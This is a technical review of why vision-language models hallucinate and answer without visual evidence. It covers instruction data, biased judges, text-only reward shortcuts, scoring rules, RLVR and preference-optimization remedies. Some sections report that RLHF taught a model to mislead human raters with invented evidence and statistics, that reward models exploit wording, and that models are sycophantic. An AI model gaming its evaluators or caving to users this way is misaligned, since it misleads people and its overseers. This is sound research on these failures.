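A model can learn to answer every question before anyone trains it on preferences. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) attributes this habit in older systems that answered questions about pictures to their training sets, most of which contained only questions that could be answered from the image. A system trained on such a set learns to always give an answer, because that was the right response in every example. VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, is an exception, since 28% of its questions are unanswerable.

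Datasets can also discard annotators' doubts. In an example from *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024), ten people answered the question "Is the bird female?" Six said yes, two said no, one said maybe and one didn't know. A dataset that keeps only the most common answer teaches the model to say "yes". The study instead turns such questions into training examples with answers like "I don't know if the bird is female."

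*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) lists a related cause of hallucination, an imbalance between positive and negative examples. A negative example might be a question about an object that isn't in the picture.

A gap like this in the instruction data can carry over into preference training. Many of the most effective methods sample both answers in a pair from the model itself. If the model never generates "I can't tell", no pair contains that reply, so training can't reward it directly. *Drawing the Line* (2024) avoided this problem by training LLaVA-1.5 first on 11,000 examples, about a quarter of them with "I don't know" answers, and then on about 24,000 preference pairs.

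### Descriptions too detailed for the model

Instruction data can also teach a model to invent details even when every description in it is true. For example, a training caption might mention a silver wristwatch that is no longer visible once the photograph is shrunk to fit the encoder. Because the image tokens contain no trace of the watch, the model can lower its loss on that detail only by learning when people in such scenes tend to wear one. This trains it to guess at things it can't see.

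*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, proposed that a model learns to hallucinate when its training descriptions include too many details it can't see at its image resolution. Many researchers had blamed errors in the descriptions, but hallucination fell significantly when the developers raised the resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, and they concluded that a model can tolerate a few such errors. However, a higher resolution also helps the model see better when it answers, so the drop can't be attributed to training alone.

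In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and changed the data, fine-tuning their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose significantly. Some of that rise may come from saying more, but imitation alone made the model hallucinate more, without any preference data.

A model also has to learn when to end its answer. *Less is More* (2024) argues that overly detailed training descriptions weaken its tendency to stop once it has described what it perceives. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) adapts training captions to each model by simplifying details that the model doesn't know.

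### Judges that favour the more informative answer

Preference training adds the biases of whoever compares the answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the name of a park. One answer says that the name isn't visible in the picture, while the other supplies a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer. A vision-language model acting as judge chose the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the name. The model could therefore read the image correctly but didn't use that information in its verdict.

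To measure how common this is, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, then compared the judges' verdicts with human preferences. GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, well below chance, when they preferred the less informative one. The 59-point gap shrank to 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long, so a preference for length doesn't explain most of it.

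GPT-4o judged informativeness as well as quality, which may exaggerate its own gap, and its instructions were to value depth and detail. But the human annotators had the same criteria and still rejected detailed answers that were false. When GPT-4o had to correct both answers against the image before comparing them, its agreement on the harder pairs rose to 45.3%.

Zou and colleagues also removed the images. The accuracy of the six judges they tested fell by at most about four points, and GPT-4o's fell from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. The share of verdicts that changed could be larger than the drop in accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) criticizes such comparisons for this reason and for mixing the effect of a missing image with the effect of what an image shows.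 *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) separates these effects in one of its tests by adding either an unnecessary picture or a blank one to a text question.

Newer judges are still less reliable than people. According to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, frontier models score 10 to 25 points below humans on the benchmark MMRB2.

### Reward models that work without images

Reward models can learn to judge from text even when their training includes the images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on new pairs from the same dataset. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the models picked the preferred answer.

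| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| In training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Never | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The RLHF-V result is surprising because annotators had rewritten only the false parts of each answer. The corrected answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs, but the text-only models remained accurate on test pairs balanced for length, so the corrections must leave other clues in the wording. This weakens the explanation that plain DPO succeeds with RLHF-V's data because the pairs offer few textual shortcuts.

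A shortcut learned from one dataset often fails on another. The reward models that used images were right 91.4% of the time on data like their training data but only 68.1% of the time on the other datasets. Their accuracy there averaged 39.5 percentage points lower on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may be harder, but a gap this large suggests that the reward models relied heavily on the same textual clues.

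Such clues don't always reward made-up details. POVID created its rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, so the preferred answer was longer in only 31.5% of pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to penalize extra description, whether true or false. Training a vision-language model with that reward model would probably make it more cautious without making it check the image.

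### Human raters and plausible answers

The best-known evidence on human evaluators comes from text-only tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read carefully in that time. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

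RLHF made evaluators approve the models' output more often, but the output was barely more correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF, % | After, % | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
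| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case, it made up statistics that persuaded an evaluator.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the passages to 482 tokens, so at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to a newer model and the general reward model, and let the newer model reason before answering. RLHF then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

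They did not repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward model. In their replication of the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore an important fault, but other changes also affected the result.

These faults make Wen and colleagues' numbers a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But a reward model that scores answers about a passage it never received is much like one that scores image descriptions from their wording. In both cases, the model being trained can earn a higher reward by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that the same kind of training can improve accuracy when both the model and its evaluator have the evidence.

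### Agreeing with the user about an image

Raters may also reward a model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with them. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture, but both changed their answer to two when the user hinted that there were two. According to *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), tests with MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for vision-language models, showed the same tendency across ten tasks, especially when the user sounded assertive.

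Pressure from a user can affect a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) also examines the model's written reasoning, and records whether its account of the image changes when a user objects. A reader who sees only the revised description might think the model had looked again and corrected itself.

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) applies pressure only after a model has answered correctly. Models that gave in more to a supposed expert also tended to give in more to emotional appeals (correlation 0.74). But models more prone to mimicry tended to give in less to authority (−0.51), so a single sycophancy score can hide different weaknesses.

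These results come from finished models, so none of them shows that preference training caused the behaviour. The habit of copying false numbers, which Rudman and colleagues studied, may even predate any training on images. Rewards can also work against sycophancy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. However, the two models differ in other ways too, and the test used typical ChatGPT conversations rather than disputes about images.

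### When a guess never loses

Even a perfectly informed evaluator can encourage guessing if its scoring rule gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p when it answers and zero when it abstains, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used such a rule, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

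They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 30% sure that a blurred sign says "Bakery". Under the usual rule, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points (the paper gives 2 here, but its own formula gives 3). Answering then averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. If it were 80% sure, answering would average 0.2 points, so it should answer.

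The penalty works only if the evaluator notices mistakes. Suppose raters accept every correct answer and also 70% of the wrong ones, about the highest rate in Wen and colleagues' study. Of the model's guesses, 30% are right, 49% are wrong but accepted, and 21% are wrong and rejected. The expected score is 0.30 + 0.49 − 0.21 × 3 = 0.16, so the model again gains by guessing, despite the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining on text already produces errors about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why later training doesn't replace those errors with "I don't know". They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy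 closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

The argument depends on developers choosing methods that raise benchmark scores. A scoring rule affects a model more directly when it is also the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards for text models. When a correct answer earned one point and anything else earned zero, the models soon stopped abstaining almost entirely. They continued to abstain on some questions when abstaining earned zero and a mistake earned −1.

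The reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one "I don't know" averages 0.5, so training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the mistakes. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of −1 for each wrong answer, the second group averages −0.875, so training favours the abstention.

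*KARL* (2026) found that a fixed penalty can make a model abstain so often early in training that it stops trying questions it could have learned to answer. The penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5, and many answers fall below that at the start of training.

### Which stage is responsible?

A finished model's habit of answering without evidence may have started before preference training. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this with Tülu 3, a text model whose developers released a version after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both tended to make the model better at recognizing when to abstain. But on questions that lacked necessary context, which most resemble questions about a missing image, this ability dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before DPO. In this model, the instruction data are a more likely source of the habit than the preference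 data.

The closest evidence from vision-language models comes from Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They trained three released models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | As released | With instruction | Fine-tuning | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
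|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

The second column adds an instruction to decline if the image doesn't contain enough evidence, and the last four show the models after training, without that instruction. ORPO and SimPO are related to DPO. Every method increased abstention, so preferences can reward abstaining. Fine-tuning and ORPO, which both train the model to imitate the preferred answer, increased it most. DPO and SimPO, which only compare answers, had much smaller effects, except for DPO on Qwen. This fits the finding that DPO has trouble teaching answers the model rarely gives.

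Adding one sentence to the prompt raised abstention by 27 to 39 points, so the released models could decline many more questions than they did by default. This doesn't show that they recognized the missing evidence, because simply telling InternVL3-2B to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised abstention even more, by 41 points. Training also produced many replies that both declined and tried to answer, up to a third of InternVL3-2B's replies after ORPO.

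All the trained models still described ordinary pictures when asked, but this is an easy check and doesn't show whether they would decline specific questions that the image does answer. The study also doesn't show where the original habit of answering without evidence came from, because the released models had already been through their developers' own training.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which also tested finished models, found a similar habit in frontier models, which rarely abstained under standard prompts. They did abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence.

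To separate the possible sources, a researcher could start from one model without instruction tuning and vary three things independently. The instruction data would either include abstentions or not. The evaluator in the preference stage would either receive the image or judge from the text alone. The penalty for a mistake would either equal the penalty for an abstention or exceed it. These choices give eight versions, and the researcher would test each one after instruction tuning and again after the preference stage. The tests would use questions with no image and pairs of photographs, one that shows the answer and an edited copy that hides it.

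If the model versions trained on instruction data without abstentions already answer every question before the preference stage, the data are enough to cause the habit. If the habit grows only when the evaluator can't see the image, the cause is the evaluator's lack of access to the image. If it grows even when the evaluator can see the image but disappears when mistakes are penalized more heavily, the cause is the scoring rule. The causes may also depend on each other. For example, a penalty may have no effect on a model that has never learned to answer "I can't tell".

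## Does rewarding correct final answers weaken reliance on the image?

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. No human or AI judge rates how fluent or informative the answer is. If this training makes a model rely less on images, judges' preferences can't be the cause, so RLVR is a useful comparison for preference optimization.

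Most of the research uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which favours answers whose reward is above the average of several attempts at the same question. Each answer gets the score

A = (R − m) / s

R is the answer's reward, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model answers a question about an X-ray five times and is right twice, once by reading the X-ray and once by guessing from the question's wording. Both correct answers score about 1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82, so training reinforces the guess as much as the reading. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that every step of an answer gets equal credit. A false description of the X-ray therefore becomes more likely if a correct answer follows it.

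### Medical questions with the wrong image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three released versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one with no medical training, one trained with RLVR on 23,000 medical questions without images, and one trained with RLVR on an unreported number of questions with images from PMC-VQA. It tested each version on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, asking each question with its own image, with a plain grey image, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

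The Visual Reliance Score is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the mismatched one. Image Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the answer changes when the mismatched image replaces the real one. The Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate is the share of all responses that make a visual claim but whose final answer stays the same after the swap. A statement counts as a visual claim if it uses words such as "visible" or "irregular" and adds something that wasn't in the question.

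| All four benchmarks | Before RLVR | Text-only RLVR | Image-text RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual Reliance Score | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Image Sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Image Sensitivity fell only in the model trained with images, where it fell on all four benchmarks. That model changed 34 fewer of its 400 answers than the original did, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. It answered only nine more questions correctly, which could easily be due to chance.

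An answer can stay the same even when a model uses the image, because two images can have the same correct answer. If the liver looks normal in both scans, a model that examines each one carefully will give the same answer for both. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same made no use of the image.

The clearest sign of a text shortcut comes from PMC-VQA, the source of the third model's training questions. RLVR raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the real images and from 25% to 44% with mismatched ones. The model evidently learned ways to answer these questions without the right image.

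The evidence from VQA-RAD is weaker than it first appears. Both trained models answered 63% of its questions correctly, up from 54% before training. When the images were blank, the text-trained model and the original model each kept 81% of their accuracy. In the image-trained model, Image Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, while the Visual Reliance Score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Zafar and colleagues attribute that rise to better text shortcuts, but a model that used only the text would give the same answer whatever the image, so its Visual Reliance Score would be zero.

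If all 100 questions were yes-or-no, the published figures imply that swapping the image turned 26 of the original model's right answers wrong and 17 of its wrong answers right. After image-text training, these numbers were 23 and 6. Sensitivity therefore fell mainly because swapped images turned fewer wrong answers right by luck, which isn't a loss of grounding.

On PathVQA, which asks about tissue slides, the text-trained model got 56% right with the correct slides and 65% with the wrong ones, a Visual Reliance Score of −0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the difference may be due to chance. The original model scored 62% with both the correct and the wrong slides, so the correct slides hadn't helped it either.

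The models made visual claims in 68% to 74% of their responses, and 38% to 43% of all responses combined a claim with an unchanged answer. The 38% comes from the original model, so RLVR added at most five points. The measure doesn't test whether a claim is true, so an accurate description counts as hallucinated if the answer stays the same. If visual claims were unrelated to whether an answer changed, the three rates would be about 35%, 37% and 42%, close to the measured ones. The increase therefore mostly reflects the fall in Image Sensitivity.

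The text-trained model failed more obviously in one case, when Zafar and colleagues asked whether a patient's liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. Its reply included the caveat that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal. This looks like a disposition to answer, because the model answered despite the caveat. The image-trained model replied that it couldn't say definitively.

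### Longer reasoning and misleading captions

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a broader loss on general images. All eight reasoning models they tested did worse on five perception benchmarks than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. Models trained only with reinforcement learning lost less than models that had first learned to imitate written reasoning, so the imitation stage may cause part of the loss. But the models came from different projects with different training data, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain any to isolate the cause.

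Liu and colleagues also lengthened or shortened the models' reasoning by shifting their internal activations. As reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and perception questions needed less reasoning than maths questions. To compare models across lengths, they rescaled perception and reasoning performance to run from 0 to 1, plotted perception against reasoning, and measured the area under the curve. This score averaged 0.57 for the four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning and 0.50 for the two that had also been trained by imitation.

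Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to attention, because the reasoning models attended less to image tokens, especially in long answers. But less attention doesn't necessarily mean that the image matters less. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the image while Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects step by step. Blocking it near the start of the answer reduced accuracy, but blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. When the prompt listed the objects' colours, which the model needed for the count, blocking did no harm at any point. Attention can therefore fall late in an answer because the model has already written down what it needed from the image.

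Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions and tested it at intervals. Some test prompts included a false caption, such as one that gave the wrong number of chairs. Accuracy rose during training even with false captions, but it stayed well below the accuracy without them. Meanwhile, the model's written reasoning agreed with its final answer less often.

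That disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the answers are less grounded in the image. Zhao and colleagues also tested released models by starting their reasoning with a false statement. The models that most often answered correctly despite this also contradicted their reasoning most often. Their answers may have come from the image even though their written reasoning followed the false statement.

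When five released models were given an "I'm not sure" option, they chose it for between 0.3% and 9.9% of the questions with false captions, and their accuracy tended to fall. Having to choose an answer therefore doesn't alone explain their failures either. Closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted misleading text better, so reasoning about images doesn't inevitably cause this weakness.

Zhao and colleagues then added captions or openings to the reasoning, some true and some false, to 40% of the training questions. This brought accuracy with false captions close to its normal level, but the model's answers still became less consistent with its reasoning. Rewarding an answer only if it was correct and matched the reasoning kept the two consistent. But when the team combined this reward with the added text, the model tended to follow the true captions and reasoning instead of learning to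 tell true from false. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets.

### Training on blank images

If RLVR teaches a model to use images, replacing the training images with blank ones should remove most of the benefit. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with geometry problems in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. The table gives the average score on four maths benchmarks, which kept their normal images.

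| Model | Before RLVR | Real training images | Blank images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.7 | 44.7 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |

Training with real images made little difference to what the larger model learned, but it could still use images when it answered. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the test images with blank ones lowered the 7B model's score by 21.7 points before training and by 22.8 points after training with real images. For the 3B model, the drops were 15.9 and 18.6 points. By this measure, RLVR slightly increased both models' reliance on the image.

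Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did find that a smaller model got worse at reading plots. They tested it on pairs of plots with the same question but different answers, and counted a pair as solved only if both answers were right, so a model that gave both plots the same answer based on the wording always failed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B initially solved 45.5% of the pairs that required finding a named point and reading its coordinate. Two long training runs on geometry problems with real images raised its geometry accuracy from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the share of pairs it solved fell to 40.7% and 41.3%.

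These runs also updated the image encoder, so worse perception could explain part of the loss. But when Ye and colleagues trained three models on grey images with the encoder frozen, those models lost many of the same pairs. When all three got the same plot wrong in a lost pair, they gave the same wrong answer in 39 of 40 cases. So changing the language model alone can cause such errors.

The loss doesn't occur in every model. After training on real geometry images, the 7B model solved 3.5 percentage points more of the pairs than before.

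### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues produced a gain instead of a loss without adding any reward for perception. They trained models on plots of 8 or 12 labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question's wording gives no clue to the answer. After 30 training steps, the share of pairs the 3B model solved had risen by 13 percentage points. The 7B model's share rose from 76.8% to 94.8% in 100 steps.

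Training raised the 7B model's accuracy at finding the right point and reading its coordinate on new 20-point plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of this improvement. When each training prompt included a caption containing the answer, the gain after 30 steps was 12.0 percentage points instead of 32.3, although the model still earned nearly the full reward. The image encoder was frozen, so the model improved by making better use of the information the encoder already supplied, which is what a remedy for image neglect should achieve.

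Training only on these plots lowered the 7B model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the training mixture was one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions, that accuracy was 51.9%, and the model kept more than 80% of the gain on 20-point plots.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, changed the training objective instead. They had examined 200 errors by a GRPO-trained model and attributed 67% to perception. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to GRPO that training maximizes:

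+ γ · KL( π(y | v, x) ‖ π(y | v′, x) )

Here v′ is the image with a large part hidden, for example 60%, and γ sets the term's weight. The term rewards the model when hiding part of the image changes the probability of its answer. Perception errors fell by 30.5% compared with ordinary GRPO. On the four benchmarks that depend most on images, the 7B model's average rose from 54.1% to 59.4%, but about three quarters of that gain came from one counting test.

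Wang and colleagues compared PAPO with GRPO rather than with the model before training, so their results don't show that PAPO reversed a loss of reliance on the image. PAPO's added term has no upper limit, and maximizing it too far can make the model stop giving useful answers. They reduced this risk by also penalizing randomness in the model's output.

Some methods reward perception directly. *ViCrit* (2025) gives a model an image and a caption with a mistake, and rewards it for locating the mistake. This training improved the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL across ten benchmarks. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes Perception-R1, which adds a reward for reporting the visual evidence accurately in the reasoning.

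### What follows for preference optimization

Better raters alone can't guarantee that preference optimization teaches a model to use images. RLVR has no raters, yet it can still reinforce answering from the text without using the image when the question's wording predicts the answer. DPO has the same weakness when wording predicts the preferred response.

Developers can check their data for such shortcuts before training. Ye and colleagues had the 7B model answer each training question about their plots 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. Without the image, the model was right only 0.3% of the time. For preference data, developers can similarly check whether a text-only model can identify the preferred answer, as Li and colleagues' reward models usually could.

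The RLVR results don't show that DPO makes models neglect images. Most of these experiments used maths or multiple-choice questions, whose short answers a model can sometimes guess, and the reward didn't depend on any description before the answer. Preference pairs can give more precise feedback, as RLHF-V's corrections do.

Comparing answers with and without the image can help in both kinds of training. *Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to DPO that rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely when its text tokens can attend to the image than when that attention is blocked. Unlike mDPO's cropping, blocking attention leaves the image intact, so the model can't lower the loss just by recognizing a damaged image.

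## Which interventions address which cause?

A model that can't make out a distant sign needs more detail in its input, which higher resolution, more image tokens or a better encoder can supply. In Ding and colleagues' tests, extra tokens greatly improved answers about small objects. Preference training usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can't recover detail the encoder loses. It may still help a model that receives the detail but misreads it.

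### Learning from clearer and poorer views

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets such misreadings. It uses images and questions from RLHF-V's data without the human corrections, and the model itself produces both answers in each pair.

The model is told to find the relevant region before answering. An algorithm then slides boxes of several sizes over the model's attention map and picks the box that stands out most from its surroundings. The model answers once with a separate close-up of this region added, and once with the region partly erased from the photograph. Training teaches the model to prefer the answer it gave with the close-up.

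Another pair trains the model to handle poor images. The rejected answer comes from a copy of the photograph with random noise added, and the preferred answer comes from the clean original. The model receives the noisy copy during training, so it learns to give the answer that came from the clean image even when the image is degraded.

DPO on the close-up pairs could still reward a preference based on wording, so Zhang and colleagues add a calibration loss:

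L_calib = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | v, v_c, x) / π(y⁺ | v_e, x) ) − β log( π₀(y⁻ | v, v_c, x) / π₀(y⁻ | v_e, x) ) )

Here v_c is the close-up and v_e is the photograph with the region erased. The second half contains only the frozen reference model, so training can't change it. The loss falls only if training raises the preferred answer's probability with the close-up relative to its probability with the region erased. Like mDPO's image term and PAPO's perception-aware reward, this loss rewards a model when the image affects its answer.

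The table compares the method with DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections.

| Model and measure | Before | DPO on corrections | P²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, faulty descriptions on AMBER, % | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, F1 on POPE | 85.1 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, faulty descriptions on AMBER, % | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, faulty descriptions on AMBER, % | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |

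The advantage over human corrections may be smaller than it looks. V-DPO, Xie and colleagues' method, reached 27.3% when trained on RLHF-V's corrections, close to P²-DPO's 26.7%. Zhang and colleagues' ablation study lists a higher rate, 29.3%, for the full P²-DPO method. Removing the close-up pairs raised the rate to 34.7%, and removing the noise pairs raised it to 33.6%, so the two kinds of pair seem to work best together.

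Tests of the intended mechanism gave mixed results. On POPE images with moderately strong noise, the trained LLaVA's F1 was more than 4 points above the original's. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the ratio of attention inside the correct box to attention outside it rose only from 5.54 to 5.64 when averaged over all layers. A larger rise, from 14.7 to 18.7, matches the figures for layer 14 alone, where attention was already most focused.

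P²-DPO could also teach a model to guess. Suppose a model mentions the phone in a distant person's hand when it sees the clean photograph, and noise then hides the phone. Training rewards the model for still mentioning the phone, even though its input no longer shows one. The close-up pairs carry a similar risk, because a close-up can reveal details too small for the image tokens of the full photograph to capture. Zhang and colleagues present correct answers about badly degraded images as a success, but they did not test whether the model would abstain when the degradation destroyed the evidence.

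### Questions that assume too much

Better visual recognition does little for a model that accepts whatever the question assumes. *When Prompts Override Vision* introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that separates this problem from poor recognition by asking four questions about each photograph. For a baseball scene, three questions ask whether the image contains a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) or a baseball cap (absent but likely). The fourth asks what logo appears on the batter's cap, even though there is no cap.

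To find likely objects, the researchers measured how often pairs of objects appear together:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) )

P(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is positive when two objects occur together more often than chance would produce. For each photograph, the researchers added up a candidate's positive scores with all the objects present, then chose the highest-scoring candidate that was absent. These are the percentages of correct answers on 3,000 photographs:

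| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | Question that assumes the likely object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

The last two columns concern the same object in the same photograph, so the difference between them must come from how the question is asked. For at least 48% of the photographs, LLaVA answered that the object was absent when asked directly but answered as if it were present when the question assumed it was, which is strong evidence of image neglect.

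The lower scores on likely objects are harder to interpret. The study attributes them to learned associations, but a likely object may also resemble something in the scene, as a helmet resembles a cap. Qwen2-VL-7B's high score also deserves some caution, because that model helped determine which objects were present when the detector's output was uncertain.

The study's remedy, HalluVL-DPO, trains a model on 20,000 preference pairs about generated images. An image generator receives lists of objects to include and to leave out, and a detector checks the result. The model then answers questions about the image, with hints added to some prompts. A correct hint, for example that there is no cap, helps produce a preferred answer, and a misleading hint produces a rejected one. For some questions about objects that are present, GPT-5 mini instead writes a rejected answer with a wrong detail, such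 as calling blue lights red.

When only one of the two prompts for a long description had a hint, Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185. Training on these pairs alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. The researchers therefore also made pairs whose two prompts had opposite hints, and pairs in which they replaced one sentence of a description with a false one and let the model continue. With both methods, the preferred and rejected descriptions were nearly equal in length.

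The weighted version multiplies each pair's DPO loss by 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 mini assigns a weight of 1 if the two answers mean nearly the same thing, 2 if they mention the same objects with different details, and 3 if only one mentions a particular object. The researchers then divide each weight by the average weight for that type of question, so that no type dominates just because its answers differ more.

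The next table gives results for the weighted version. Its middle rows come from CP-Bench, an earlier benchmark of questions with true and false premises.

| Correct responses, % | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a false premise (HalluScope) | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Rejects a false premise (CP-Bench) | 0.5 | 73.5 | 19.2 | 75.0 |
| Accepts a true premise (CP-Bench) | 100 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |
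| Says "yes" to a present object | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Says "no" to a likely absent object | 58.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

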